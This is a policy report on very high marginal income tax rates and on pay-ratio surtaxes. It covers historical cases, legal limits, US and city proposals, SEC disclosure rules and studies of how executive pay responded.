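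Britain deliberately set a top rate of 98%, but only on investment income. From 1974 to 1979 the top rate on earnings was 83%, and a surcharge added 15 percentage points on investment income. A top-rate taxpayer who received another £1,000 in interest kept £20. In 1968, a one-year charge on investment income had pushed the top marginal rate to 136%. That charge applied to income from the previous tax year, so people could not avoid it by changing their investments.

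Wealthy investors could plan around the 98% rate by buying government bonds, because gains on the bonds were tax-free if the owner held them for more than a year. For example, an investor could buy a bond for £80 that paid only £3 a year in interest and returned £100 when it matured. The government took almost all the interest but did not tax the £20 gain.

Executives could not convert their salaries into bonds, but many companies gave them cars and other lightly taxed benefits. Top pay was low in those years, but the government was also restricting it directly. The 1975 incomes policy allowed no raises for people who earned more than £8,500 a year. Margaret Thatcher's government cut the top rate on earnings to 60% in 1979.

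### France's 75% tax

François Hollande promised in the 2012 presidential campaign to tax earnings above €1 million at 75%. The Constitutional Council, which can strike down French laws before they take effect, rejected the first version that December because it taxed each person separately, while French income tax applies to households. A couple with one income of €1.2 million would have owed the tax, while a couple who earned €900,000 each would not have.

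The government then moved the tax to employers. For pay in 2013 and 2014, a company owed 50% of whatever it paid anyone above €1 million, up to a limit of 5% of its turnover. Social contributions brought the total charge on pay above €1 million to roughly 75%. An executive on €3 million cost the company an extra €1 million in the new tax. The executive's own tax rate did not change, so only the company had a new reason to hold pay down.

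The tax raised about €260 million on pay for 2013 and €160 million on pay for 2014, while the government's deficit was over €80 billion. The rate was 50%, so companies paid at least €520 million above the threshold in the first year and €320 million in the second, a fall of 38%.

Some companies probably cut pay, but others may only have delayed it. Companies knew the tax would end after 2014, so they could avoid it by postponing bonuses until 2015. They could not avoid a permanent tax this way, so the fall in taxed pay is a poor guide to how much one would lower salaries.

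Football clubs protested most loudly and threatened to strike in November 2013. The turnover limit protected the richest clubs. Paris Saint-Germain, with a turnover of about €400 million, could owe no more than €20 million however much it paid its players. AS Monaco played in the French league but was outside French tax law. The actor Gérard Depardieu announced a move to Belgium in 2012, before any version of the tax had taken effect.

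### Routes around a high rate

The easiest way to respond to a tax increase is to change when you receive income. Britain announced in 2009 that it would tax income above £150,000 at 50% from the following April. The tax authority later estimated that people had taken £16 billion to £18 billion of income early to avoid the new rate. Austan Goolsbee found that American executives exercised share options early, before the 1993 increase, which made the short-run elasticity of taxable income larger than 1. After a year or two, the elasticity was at most 0.4 and possibly zero.

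Owners can also leave profits in a company. Between 1954 and 1963, American companies paid 52% tax on most of their profits, and the tax on long-term capital gains was at most 25%. If an owner in the 91% bracket took $1 million of profit as salary, they kept $90,000. If the company kept the money, it had $480,000 left after tax. If that raised the value of the owner's shares by $480,000, the owner could sell them, pay $120,000 in tax and keep $360,000, four times as much as from the salary.

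Auten and Splinter's estimate of the top 1%'s share of income in 1960 rises from 8.1% to 10.3% when they include income missing from personal tax returns, mostly company profits. By this estimate, the top 1%'s share was about a quarter larger than the returns suggest.

Employees can sometimes turn pay into capital gains too. A 1950 American law let executives pay the capital gains rate on profits from certain share options. In Britain, Arun Advani and Andy Summers found that counting taxable capital gains as income raised the top 1%'s share of income by about three percentage points in recent years. Some of those gains are ordinary investment profits, but others are pay or business income taken as capital gains.

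Shareholders can borrow instead of selling their shares. A founder with $1 billion in shares might borrow $20 million to live on, and a loan is not taxed as income. If the founder still owns the shares at death, American law treats the heirs as having bought them at their value on that date, so nobody pays income tax on the earlier gain. Edward Fox and Zachary Liscow estimate that new borrowing equals only 1% to 2% of the economic income of the wealthiest 1% of Americans. Most of this group save more than they spend. But they now pay at most about 24% of the gain in federal tax when they sell shares, and far more of them would probably borrow if the rate were 100%.

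Researchers have better data on emigration than on perks, which companies rarely report in full. Henrik Kleven, Camille Landais and Emmanuel Saez studied European football and found that when players keep 10% less of their income after tax, the number of foreign players in a country falls by about 10%, but the number of domestic players falls by only 1.5%. Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva found the same pattern among the most successful inventors, though those working in their home country responded even less than domestic football players did.

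Moving within a country is easier than moving abroad. California raised its top rates by up to three percentage points in 2012. Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu found that an extra 0.8% of the highest earners left the state the next year. Departures and lower reported income together cost the state 45% of the additional revenue it would otherwise have collected from the top bracket.

These studies cover much smaller changes than a 100% rate would bring. Under the 100% tax in the first section's example, someone who earned $10 million would keep $700,000, compared with $6 million in a country with a flat rate of 40%. Americans could not avoid the tax just by moving abroad, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. They would also have to give up their citizenship, and the wealthiest would then owe tax on their unsold gains.

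### Legal limits on confiscatory taxes

American courts have generally refused to strike down taxes just because the rate is high. European courts have been more willing to do so, although none has set a maximum rate that applies everywhere.

The best-known case is *N.K.M. v. Hungary*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2013. Hungary had imposed a 98% tax on the part of public employees' severance pay above 3.5 million forints, or roughly €12,000. Hungary's constitutional court annulled an early version in 2010, but parliament then limited that court's powers over tax law and passed the tax again. N.K.M., a civil servant who lost her job after 30 years, paid about 52% of her severance in tax when the general income tax rate was 16%.

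The court found that Hungary had violated her right to property. Besides the rate, it objected that the tax took effect about ten weeks before her job ended, applied to money she had earned through past service, and fell on a small group just as they became unemployed. The judges explicitly left open whether such a rate would be unlawful in general. A 100% rate on future income above €1 million, announced years ahead, would raise few of the same objections, so the ruling may not prevent such a tax.

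Germany's Federal Constitutional Court seemed to set a stricter limit in 1995, when it wrote in a wealth tax case that the total tax on income from property should stay close to half. In 2006 it ruled that this was not a general limit and upheld a combined burden of nearly 60% on a business owner. It added that high taxes must still leave the taxpayer a reasonable reward for economic success. A 100% marginal rate leaves no reward above the threshold, so it would probably fail this test even if the average rate were much lower.

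French law comes closest to a numerical limit on marginal rates. The Constitutional Council rejected Hollande's first tax because it treated households unequally, without deciding whether 75% was too high. But in the same ruling it struck down as excessive marginal rates of about 75% on certain company pensions and 90.5% on anonymous savings bonds. The Council of State, which advises the government, concluded in 2013 that any personal rate above two-thirds risked being struck down.

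A 100% income tax would therefore almost certainly fail in France. The Council upheld the tax on employers because the company owed it, and did not count it as part of the employee's tax bill. A government can take more than two-thirds of what a company spends on an executive's extra pay if it collects part of the money from the company.

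## Extra taxes on companies with wide pay ratios

Like France's tax on employers, a pay-ratio surtax falls on the company, but it depends on the pay ratio rather than on high pay alone. A board can still choose a wide ratio if it thinks its executive is worth the extra tax. American legislators and campaigners have proposed charging a share of the company's profit, a share of its sales, or a multiple of the executive's pay.

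### A higher tax rate on profits

The Tax Excessive CEO Pay Act of 2025 would raise the 21% federal corporate tax rate by up to five percentage points. For a company with $10 billion of taxable profit and a median employee on $60,000, it would work like this:

| Pay ratio | Added to the tax rate | Chief executive's pay | Surtax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | None | Up to $3 million | None |
| Above 50, up to 100 | 0.5 points | Up to $6 million | $50 million |
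| Above 100, up to 200 | 1 point | Up to $12 million | $100 million |
| Above 200, up to 300 | 2 points | Up to $18 million | $200 million |
| Above 300, up to 400 | 3 points | Up to $24 million | $300 million |
| Above 400, up to 500 | 4 points | Up to $30 million | $400 million |
| Above 500 | 5 points | Above $30 million | $500 million |

If the company pays its chief executive $21 million, the ratio is 350 to 1 and the surtax is $300 million. Cutting the pay to $17.9 million lowers the ratio to about 298 to 1 and the surtax to $200 million. The $3.1 million pay cut saves the company $100 million in tax, about $32 for each dollar cut.

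The saving would take time, because the bill uses a five-year average. A company that had paid $21 million for years would have to pay $17.9 million for five years before its average fell below 300 to 1. It could also bring the average down in one year by cutting pay to $6 million, then return to $21 million for the next four.

The tax gives a board no reason to cut executive pay unless the cut moves the company into a lower surtax bracket. Ignoring the averaging, lowering pay from $21 million to $18.1 million saves no tax, but cutting another $100,000 saves $100 million. The surtax also stops rising above 500 to 1, so a company above that level could double its executive's pay without owing more. Walmart's ratio averaged 1,091 to 1 from 2020 to 2024, according to the *Tax Excessive CEO Pay Act 2025 FAQs* from Sen. Sanders's office. It would have to cut its top pay by more than half to lower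 its surtax by one percentage point.

When a small pay cut saves a lot of tax, companies also have a reason to hide pay. The company in the example could cut reported pay by $3.1 million, give the executive $20 million in a form the formula doesn't count, and still be about $83 million better off.

The company could instead raise its median pay to $70,000, which would bring the ratio down to 300 without cutting the executive's pay. If it has 100,000 employees and a tenth of them earn between $60,000 and $70,000, raising them all to $70,000 would cost roughly $50 million a year, half of what it would save in tax. The tax gives a large company a much stronger reason to raise wages than a pay-ratio cap does. But the raises would go to people in the middle, and almost nobody earning less than $60,000 would get one.

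Automating or outsourcing low-paid jobs would also raise a company's median pay. The bill requires the Treasury to stop companies from changing their workforce to manipulate the ratio, but it would be hard to prove that a company bought machines for that reason.

The bill uses the pay of a company's highest-paid employee, even if that is not the chief executive, so a company is not exempt just because its founder takes a token salary. DoorDash's chief operating officer, for example, earned $13.6 million in 2024, 357 times the company's median pay. The bill also covers private companies with at least $100 million in yearly sales.

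### What the profit surtax might raise

The sponsors estimate that the bill would raise $150 billion over ten years if companies' pay patterns stay the same. Actual revenue would probably be lower. The company in the example could avoid the whole $300 million by paying its chief executive $3 million, and a board that cared only about cost would do that. If most large companies did the same, the tax would raise very little.

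The surtax would raise some money from automation profits because it grows with profit. On $100 billion of taxable profit, a company with Nvidia's ratio of 129 to 1 would owe $1 billion, and one with Lumentum's 2,884 to 1 would owe $5 billion. Sanders's office calculates that Tesla could owe up to $100 billion over a decade if Elon Musk receives his full award. At a surtax rate of 5%, that implies taxable profits of about $2 trillion. The surtax would still take only 5% of the profit, and a highly automated company with a few well-paid employees might owe nothing.

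### A tax based on the pay itself

The July 2026 version of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's Curtailing Executive Overcompensation Act would charge companies a separate tax without changing the corporate tax rate. The tax would start at a pay ratio of 50 to 1 and grow with both the ratio and the executive's pay. It would apply to public and private companies with more than $100 million in sales and $10 million in payroll, and could not exceed 1% of sales.

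Whitehouse, in *Curtailing Executive Overcompensation (CEO) Act*, gives three examples for 2025: $251.7 million for Walmart, $331.4 million for American Express and $324.9 million for Apple. They all fit the following formula to within 2%, although the summary does not state it:

*tax = (ratio − 50)% × (executive's pay − 50 × median pay)*

At Walmart, the ratio of 958 gives a rate of 908%, which applies to the $27.7 million of pay above 50 times the median. Using this formula, the two bills treat the company in the earlier example very differently:

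| Case | Surtax on profit | Tax based on pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of $21 million | $300 million | $54 million |
| Pay cut to $17.9 million | $200 million | $37 million |
| Pay of $21 million, median raised to $70,000 | $200 million | $44 million |
| Pay of $42 million | $500 million | $254 million |
| Pay of $21 million, profit of only $1 billion | $30 million | $54 million |

Whitehouse's version has no steps, so even a small pay cut lowers the company's tax. Each extra dollar of pay adds about $6 in tax at 350 to 1 and $1 at 100 to 1, and the amount keeps rising above 500 to 1. But this version gives the company less reason to raise wages. Lifting the median to $70,000 would save $10 million in tax, less than the $50 million cost of the raises.

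Limiting the tax to 1% of sales weakens the incentive to restrain executive pay at smaller companies. A company with $1 billion in sales and median pay of $60,000 would reach the $10 million limit at executive pay of about $10.7 million, so raising that pay to $30 million would add no tax. The limit would also reduce Tesla's tax. Its sales are a little under $100 billion a year, so it would owe less than $1 billion on Musk's award of $158.3 billion.

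Whitehouse estimates that the tax would have raised more than $8 billion in 2024 from the 100 US companies with the highest sales. Like the other bill's estimate, this assumes companies would not have changed their pay levels. Congress has passed neither bill.

### Portland

Portland, Oregon, adopted the first pay-ratio surtax in 2016 and began applying it in 2018. The city taxes business profits at 2.6%, but the surtax raises the rate to 2.86% for companies with pay ratios from 100 to 250 and to 3.25% for those with higher ratios. *Portland looks at hiking its CEO pay tax* (Francis, 2026) explains that only publicly traded companies owe the surtax because federal law already requires them to report the ratio. The surtax has raised about $5 million a year.

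Portland's surtax is too small to give a board much reason to cut its chief executive's pay. Starbucks pays the city around $227,500 a year in business tax, according to OPB, and at the 25% rate about $45,500 of that is surtax. To avoid the surtax, Starbucks would have to cut its chief executive's pay from $31 million to $1.7 million.

Two councillors, Mitch Green and Angelita Morillo, want a much higher charge. It would start at a pay ratio of 50 to 1 and reach 500% of the ordinary tax at 500 to 1, bringing the total rate to 15.6% of profits earned in the city. They estimate that it would raise $88 million a year from roughly 400 companies, and about $16 million of that would pay for exempting 18,000 small businesses. Starbucks's bill would rise to over $1 million, which is still small compared with its chief executive's pay.

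Opponents say the plan would drive large companies out of Portland. Brian Frank, an accountant who supports it, replied at an October hearing that the tax depends on how much a company sells in the city. Moving an office to the suburbs would not reduce the bill unless the company also gave up its Portland customers. The direct incentive to leave is therefore weak, though a company might take the tax as a sign of what the council would do next.

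Focal News' *Portland CFO Warns 'Fair Share Tax' Could Destabilize City Budget* (2026) reports that the city's finance chief warned the plan could make the city's main source of revenue dangerously volatile. With fewer small businesses paying, the budget would depend more on the profits and pay ratios of a few hundred companies. One of them could leave a bracket just because its share awards were smaller that year.

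Green and Morillo called the finance chief's memo a late attempt to sideline a popular proposal. About 35 people testified before the council in November, and the council then postponed the matter to December 2 without voting, according to Windowbox's *Portland City Council PM Session transcript, Nov 19, 2026* (2026).

### San Francisco

San Francisco taxes sales instead of profits. About 65% of voters approved the surtax in November 2020, and it took effect in 2022. Companies with ratios above 100 to 1 originally owed 0.1% of their sales in the city, with the rate rising in steps to 0.6% for ratios above 600 to 1. Some companies whose main activity in the city was running their headquarters paid a percentage of local payroll instead. The city compares the top executive's pay with that of the median employee in San Francisco, so a company's ratio there can differ greatly from the one it reports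 to investors.

A charge on sales takes a larger share of profit from businesses with thin margins. A 0.6% charge would take 30% of a supermarket's profit there if it earns 2% on its sales, but 2% of a software company's profit if it earns 30%. This makes the charge poorly suited to a policy aimed at automation profits, since companies that need few workers per dollar of sales often have wide margins.

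The tax raised about $100 million in 2023, the first year the city collected it, more than expected. In 2024, business groups won a broader tax reform that cut the surtax rates by roughly four-fifths.

Researchers do not appear to have published a sound evaluation of how either city's tax affected executives' pay, workers' wages or companies' decisions to move. San Francisco's tax would be difficult to study because remote work emptied many of the city's offices in the same years, so a simple count of departures would include many that the pandemic caused. Both cities also tax only the local part of a national company's business, so a federal surtax could have a large effect on pay even if Portland's tax had none.

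### The $1 million limit on deductions

The federal limit on deducting top executives' pay gives better evidence of how companies respond. Congress introduced it in 1993, in section 162(m) of the tax code, but exempted performance-based pay, including most share options and bonuses with shareholder-approved targets.

A company that paid a $20 million salary would therefore have lost its deduction for $19 million and paid $6.65 million more in tax at the 35% corporate rate of the time. If it had paid a $1 million salary and $19 million in options instead, it would have kept the full deduction. Many companies kept salaries at or just under $1 million, and some raised lower salaries towards that amount.

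Economists disagree about how much the rule contributed to the boom in options. Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman found in 2000 that it moved a little pay from salary to performance awards. Nancy Rose and Catherine Wolfram found in 2002 that salaries bunched near $1 million, while total pay and its link to performance barely changed. Options were already spreading before 1993, and the rising stock market made them more valuable, so the rule was probably not the main cause.

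Starting in 2018, the 2017 tax law removed the exemption for performance pay, except under contracts that companies had already signed. A company that pays an executive $20 million now owes an extra $3.99 million in tax, whether the pay is salary or shares. Lisa De Simone, Charles McClure and Bridget Stomberg studied the first years after the change and found no sign that it had reduced executives' pay. Palantir's $33 million tax cost for 2024 fits that result. From 2027, a separate law extends the limit to another five highly paid employees at each company.

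These findings are only limited evidence against the new bills. Losing the deduction costs a company 21 cents for each extra dollar of pay, while under Whitehouse's bill the same dollar would cost about $6 at a ratio of 350 to 1. Boards that ignore a cost of 21 cents might well respond to one of $6. The history of the exemption is more relevant, because it suggests that companies will quickly change the form of pay if the law favors one form over another.

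### Polls and votes

Taxes on wide pay ratios are very popular in surveys. Sen. Sanders's office cites a 2024 survey by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, in which 80% of likely voters favoured higher taxes on companies that pay their chief executives at least 50 times as much as their median worker. Support was 89% among Democrats and 71% among Republicans. The office also cites a survey in which 62% of Americans favoured an outright cap on chief executives' pay relative to workers' pay. The typical respondent would have set the cap at six to one, which is stricter than the 12-to-1 limit Swiss voters rejected.

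People also tend to underestimate the pay gap. In a 2014 study of attitudes in 40 countries, Sorapop Kiatpongsan and Michael Norton found that the typical American thought large companies' chief executives earned about 30 times as much as an unskilled worker, when the real figure was above 350. Respondents who want a limit of six to one may therefore imagine a much smaller pay cut than it would require.

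Support for San Francisco's Proposition D fell sharply during the campaign. Labour unions put the measure on the June 2026 ballot to raise the city's surtax rates. In *Taking Aim at Overpaid CEOs*, Anderson (2026) expected it to raise at least $200 million a year, while *San Francisco voters reject tax hike targeting companies with highly paid executives* (Betz, 2026) gives an estimate of up to $300 million. Anderson works at the Institute for Policy Studies and supports such taxes.

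The unions argued that the city needed the money for hospitals and other services, because it had a $600 million deficit and the federal government was cutting health funding. Most of the city's legislators agreed. Mayor Daniel Lurie and the Chamber of Commerce argued that companies would leave or decide not to open in a city still trying to fill empty shopfronts. This argument is somewhat stronger in San Francisco than in Portland, because the San Francisco tax depends partly on where a company's employees work.

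*San Francisco's 'Overpaid CEO' tax measure fails* (Gilman, 2026) reported that the measure, Proposition D, was losing 54% to 46% six days after the election. Opponents had spent $5.8 million and supporters $2.7 million. Part of the opponents' money went to Proposition C, a rival measure that would have cancelled Proposition D if both had passed and C had won more votes. Proposition C was losing 65% to 35%.

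Several factors could explain why support was 80% in the poll but 46% at the ballot box. The poll asked people nationwide about a general idea, whereas San Franciscans voted on increasing an existing local tax. They had heard that the increase would eliminate jobs, and opponents' advertising may have persuaded some of them. Turnout also differs between a June primary and a presidential election like the one in 2020, when the original tax passed. The result suggests that support depends heavily on whether voters expect the tax to hurt them too.

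In Los Angeles, a similar tax never reached the ballot. The hotel workers' union UNITE HERE Local 11 led a campaign to tax employers whose highest-paid employee earned at least 50 times the median of their Los Angeles staff. The campaign prepared two versions, one for employers with at least 300 workers and one for those with at least 1,000. The Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association's *New “Overpaid CEO Tax Ordinance” in Los Angeles* (2025) says the tax would have been one to ten times a company's ordinary city business tax. The association objected that the measure could pass with a simple majority, because courts have exempted citizens' initiatives from the two-thirds vote that California requires for taxes with a dedicated purpose.

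The campaign expected the tax to raise more than $500 million a year, mostly for housing and other services, and reported 78% support among likely voters. It also wanted to block a measure proposed by business groups to abolish the city's business tax, which would have cost the city about $800 million a year. In the LA Federation of Labor's *LA Labor Movement Prepared to Defeat Tourism Industry Backed Business Tax Repeal*, a union leader says the pay-ratio tax would cancel the repeal if it got just one more vote than the repeal.

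That contest never took place. The repeal's sponsors asked to withdraw it in May 2026, on condition that the city revise the wage rules for hotel and airport workers, according to the Los Angeles City Clerk's *Request to Withdraw City of Los Angeles Initiative Measure* (2026). LAist reports that the council then delayed those workers' $30 minimum wage from 2028 to 2030.

On May 12, nine days before the request to withdraw the repeal, SFV News Portal's *Nine Petitions for City of L.A. are Awaiting Updates* (2026) listed both versions of the pay-ratio petition among those with no recent activity. Neither version was among the eight city measures Los Angeles voted on that November. The version for employers with at least 1,000 workers remains open for signatures until December 2027.

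## Pay-ratio disclosure rules and their effect on executive pay

Portland can tax companies by their pay ratio because federal law already requires listed companies to publish it. That law, Section 953(b) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform, doesn't cap or tax the ratio. Supporters expected boards to pay chief executives less, or workers more, once everyone could see the gap. Research so far suggests that boards changed the form of chief executives' pay more than the amount, although companies with especially high ratios may have held back pay growth in later years.

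The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, took five years to write the rule. Unions supported it and the US Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to Benesch's *SEC Adopts Final Rules on CEO Pay Ratio Disclosure* (2015). The commissioners split 3 to 2 over the first draft in 2013, and the SEC received more than 287,400 comment letters before adopting the final version in August 2015. In February 2017 the SEC's acting chairman, Michael Piwowar, told staff to reconsider the rule, but the agency dropped the idea of a delay after unions and pension funds protested. Most companies published their first ratios in early 2018, for pay in 2017.

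### How an American company finds its median employee

The SEC's *Pay Ratio Disclosure* (2015) requires companies to disclose the chief executive's total pay for the year, the median pay of all other employees, and the ratio between them. Companies already had to publish the chief executive's pay, so the only new information is what the median employee earns.

To find its median employee, a company picks a date in the last three months of its financial year and ranks everyone it employs on that date by a consistent measure of pay, such as one taken from payroll or tax records. A multinational with dozens of payroll systems can rank a statistical sample instead. The company then calculates the middle employee's total pay by the same rules as the chief executive's, including bonuses, share awards and pension gains. FleetCor, a payments company, reported $34,700 for its median employee and $52,643,810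 for its chief executive, a ratio of 1,517 to 1.

The list must include part-time, seasonal, temporary and foreign staff, as well as the staff of subsidiaries. According to Mondaq, the SEC's 2013 draft based this on the law's words "all employees" but left out independent contractors, and the final rule did the same. Companies can leave out foreign staff whose countries' privacy laws block the calculation, and other foreign staff up to 5% of the workforce. They can use the same median employee for three years unless a change in the workforce or in pay would significantly alter the ratio. Small listed companies, many recently listed ones and foreign companies with American listings don't have to report.

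### Why ratios compare poorly

The rule does not let companies convert part-time pay into a full-time equivalent. Someone who works half the week for $18,000 a year counts as an $18,000 employee, even though the same job would pay $36,000 full-time. This alone can make a retailer's ratio twice that of a manufacturer paying the same hourly wage.

Suppose a company pays its chief executive $12 million and has 10,000 other employees. Of these, 4,000 work in a factory abroad for $8,000 a year, 3,200 work half-time in American shops for $18,000, and 2,800 work full-time in American offices for $60,000. Its ratio depends heavily on who counts:

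| Who counts | Median pay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All employees at their actual pay (current US rule) | $18,000 | 667 |
| Home-country employees, with part-time pay converted to full-time (British method) | $36,000 | 333 |
| Full-time American employees only (SEC proposal of November 2026) | $60,000 | 200 |
| All employees, after the shop staff move to a contractor (current US rule) | $8,000 | 1,500 |

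Contracting out the lowest-paid jobs usually lowers the ratio, but in the last row, contracting out low-paid jobs raises it because the factory workers then make up most of the workforce. Readers cannot tell from the ratio alone whether pay or the workforce changed.

Companies can influence the result in smaller ways. A retailer whose financial year ends in December can count its staff at the start of October, before it hires for Christmas. *CEO Incentives and Acquisitions* (Dasgupta, Shu and Zhu, 2025) cites an analysis by the accounting firm Deloitte of 294 S&P 500 companies, in which 21% described their median employee's job or location and 13% published an extra ratio. Comparing a company's ratio with its own earlier ones is safer than comparing it with other companies' ratios, but a single large share award can still distort a year's figure.

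### Britain's three ratios

British listed companies with more than 250 UK employees have had to publish pay ratios for financial years starting in 2019 or later. They compare the chief executive's pay with that of three employees: the one a quarter of the way up the pay ranking (the lower quartile), the one in the middle (the median) and the one three-quarters of the way up (the upper quartile). If the chief executive earns £4 million and those employees earn £25,000, £40,000 and £70,000, the ratios are 160, 100 and 57.

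The lower-quartile ratio reflects raises for low-paid workers that leave the median ratio unchanged. If this company raised the pay of its lowest-paid quarter of workers from £25,000 to £28,000 and changed nothing else, the lower-quartile ratio would fall from 160 to 143, while the median ratio would stay at 100. The three ratios also show whether a wide pay gap separates the chief executive from all workers or mainly from the lowest paid.

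The British calculation leaves out foreign staff and converts part-time pay to a full-time equivalent. This makes a supermarket easier to compare with a bank, but it hides low pay in foreign factories and the low incomes of people who cannot get enough hours. The British figure for the chief executive's pay also counts most long-term share awards when the period for meeting their targets ends, while the American figure counts them when the board grants them, so British and American ratios are not directly comparable.

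British companies also have to explain why their ratios changed, including whether the cause was a change in how they employ people. A company that automated its warehouses or contracted out its cleaning should say so. The American rule requires no such explanation, so when a company's median pay rises because it automated low-paid jobs, investors there may think its workers got a raise.

### The SEC's 2026 proposals

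In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt most listed companies from publishing a pay ratio. A company would have to publish one only if investors other than insiders held at least $2 billion of its shares and it had been filing public reports for five years, according to Davis Polk's *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies* (2026). The SEC estimates that about 81% of companies would be exempt. Orrick's *Proposed Filer Status Reforms* (2026) puts the present share at 44%, so the share that must report would fall from 56% to 19%.

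Kesner and Weinstein (2026) point out in *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* that nearly all companies in the S&P 500 and the S&P 400, an index of mid-sized companies, would still have to report a pay ratio. So the best-known surveys of pay gaps at large companies could continue. But newly listed companies of any size would not have to report a ratio for five years. An AI company could go public at a value of several hundred billion dollars and not publish its ratio until the 2030s.

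George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but objects to this plan. In a July letter to the SEC, Georgiev (2026) argues that Congress meant lighter rules for new companies to be temporary, and that the proposal would make them the permanent default. He also questions whether the SEC has the authority to exempt so many companies from rules Congress designed for public companies. The proposal was still pending in mid-November, and Davis Polk expected a decision in late 2026 or early 2027.

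A second proposal would change how the remaining companies calculate the ratio. They would count only full-time employees in the United States and identify a new median employee every five years instead of every three, according to Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Just Put Executive Pay Disclosure on a Diet*. The White House received a draft for review on August 26, according to Ho (2026), in *SEC nears proposal to scale back executive compensation disclosures*. SEC chairman Paul Atkins had compared the existing pay rules to a Frankenstein monster, and the agency received 1,031 copies of a form letter asking it to keep or strengthen them. The SEC (2026) published the proposal on November 13.

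Commissioner Daniel Gallagher already preferred counting only full-time Americans in 2013 because it would be simpler and cheaper, FM magazine's *US proposes rules to compare pay of CEO, median employee* reported at the time. It would save multinationals a good deal of work but exclude the part-time barista who is now Starbucks's median employee and most of the factory workers at Lumentum, the supplier to AI data centres. If Lumentum's typical full-time American employee earned $100,000, its ratio would fall from 2,884 to 277 without anybody's pay changing. The law still refers to "all employees", which would give opponents an obvious argument in court.

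The proposal would also replace the table from which companies take the chief executive's pay for the ratio. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes separate new tables for pay granted and pay earned during the year. The choice between them can change a company's ratio considerably.

Under the SEC's plan, most companies would publish the pay of only two executives, the chief executive and the finance chief, instead of about five. DoorDash would no longer have to publish the pay of its highly paid chief operating officer. The surtax bill that applies to a company's highest-paid employee would then need its own reporting rules. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complains that investors would find it harder to compare executives' pay with workers' pay or with company performance,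 according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog group says SEC plan would let companies hide executive pay details* (2026).

As early as 2027, the May proposal could free many companies from publishing a ratio, according to Davis Polk, but the November proposal would not change the ratios companies publish that year. The public has 60 days to comment once the November proposal appears in the Federal Register. If the SEC adopts that proposal in 2027, most companies could use the new method in 2028 and would have to use it from 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

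The May proposal could also leave Portland without a ratio for many of the companies it taxes. A $2 billion threshold would let researchers compare companies just below it, which would stop publishing their ratios, with similar ones just above it, which would continue. But companies below the threshold would also stop holding shareholder votes on pay, so it would be hard to separate the effect of ending disclosure from the effect of ending the votes.

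### What happened to pay in the first year

The most detailed published study of the American rule's first effects is by Wonjae Chang, Michael Dambra, Bryce Schonberger and Inho Suk, and its main result changed between versions. The working paper, *Does Sensationalism Affect Executive Compensation?*, compares each chief executive's pay with that of the same company's finance chief from 2013 to 2018. Both worked for the same board in the same market, but only the chief executive's pay appeared in the ratio. After disclosure began, chief executives' total pay fell by 3% relative to finance chiefs' pay, or about $200,000 for the average chief executive.

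This comparison cannot show whether a relative fall in chief executives' pay came from a change in their pay or in finance chiefs' pay. If the chief executive's pay rises by 2% and the finance chief's by 5%, the method records a relative fall of about 3% even though both were paid more. The 2018 change to the $1 million limit on deductions also affected the two jobs differently. It removed a tax reason for boards to favour performance pay for chief executives, but that reason had not applied to finance chiefs because the limit did not cover them before the change.

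The version that the Journal of Accounting Research published in 2023 compares companies instead. The rule first applied to financial years that began in 2017, so a company whose year ended on December 31, 2017 had to publish a ratio for that year, but one whose year ended in June 2017 did not. *Controversial SEC rule did little to rein in excessive CEO pay* (Biddle, 2022) reports that the researchers studied more than 2,600 companies and found no change in the average chief executive's total pay. The published result is more reliable because it compares chief executives with other chief executives and mostly covers pay from before the tax change.

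It does show that the makeup of pay changed. Companies limited the components most likely to produce bad headlines, such as share awards and perks, and chief executives' wealth came to depend less on the share price. The effect was strongest at companies that expected the most outside scrutiny. The working paper had found a similar shift. The amount chief executives gain when the share price rises by 1% fell by 7% to 12% relative to finance chiefs.

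Dambra concludes that the rule did not help shareholders, since they paid as much as before for weaker incentives. That may be too harsh, because much of what executives gain from rising share prices is luck, so a weaker link to the share price does not necessarily mean less effort. But the result is awkward for supporters of disclosure, because they wanted boards to pay less and boards instead paid the same amount in a less conspicuous form.

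The test also covers a short and unusual period. Boards usually grant share awards in the first months of the year, and in early 2017 they could not be sure that the rule would survive Piwowar's review. Companies in the comparison group knew they would have to disclose their ratios a year later, so some may have adjusted pay early. Both problems would make a real effect on total pay harder to find.

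Other early studies disagree. Dasgupta and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Knust and Oesch that also found no significant change in total pay for 2017. A 2019 working paper by Balsam and Liang found a decline, according to *Does Sensationalism Affect Executive Compensation?*

### Companies with the widest ratios

Dasgupta and colleagues split companies by whether their first disclosed ratio was above or below the median, because an average across all companies can miss a response at those with the most embarrassing ratios. They follow both groups from 2012 to 2022. After disclosure, the link between a chief executive's pay and the size of the company became 60% weaker at the high-ratio companies and stayed about the same at the low-ratio ones.

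Under the talent-matching formula, a chief executive's pay rises by about 26% if the company's value doubles while other companies stay the same size. If the link between pay and company value were 60% weaker, the raise would be about 10%.

At the high-ratio companies, the pay increase for good performance also fell by 86%, so a result that once brought an extra $500,000 would bring about $70,000. The penalty for poor performance did not change. Share awards fell most, and cash bonuses fell too. This pattern suggests that boards became reluctant to approve large increases but saw no need to soften cuts.

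Dasgupta and colleagues think the change improved some of the executives' decisions. A chief executive whose pay grows with the company can profit from a large acquisition even if the company overpays. In their model, executives whose pay depends less on size have more reason to check large deals carefully, which leaves them less time for small ones. High-ratio companies did make fewer large acquisitions and more small ones after 2017. Investors reacted better than before to the large deals and worse to the small ones, and the researchers found no immediate gain for shareholders overall.

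The 60% figure is probably too high. The study groups companies by their 2017 ratio, and some had a high ratio that year because the board had just granted an unusually large award. Their chief executives' pay would probably have fallen afterwards anyway. Graham Rozen's study of Israeli companies outside the pay cap has a similar problem. Choosing companies by a peak year can also exaggerate how closely pay followed company size before that year, because awards tend to be largest after a company has grown.

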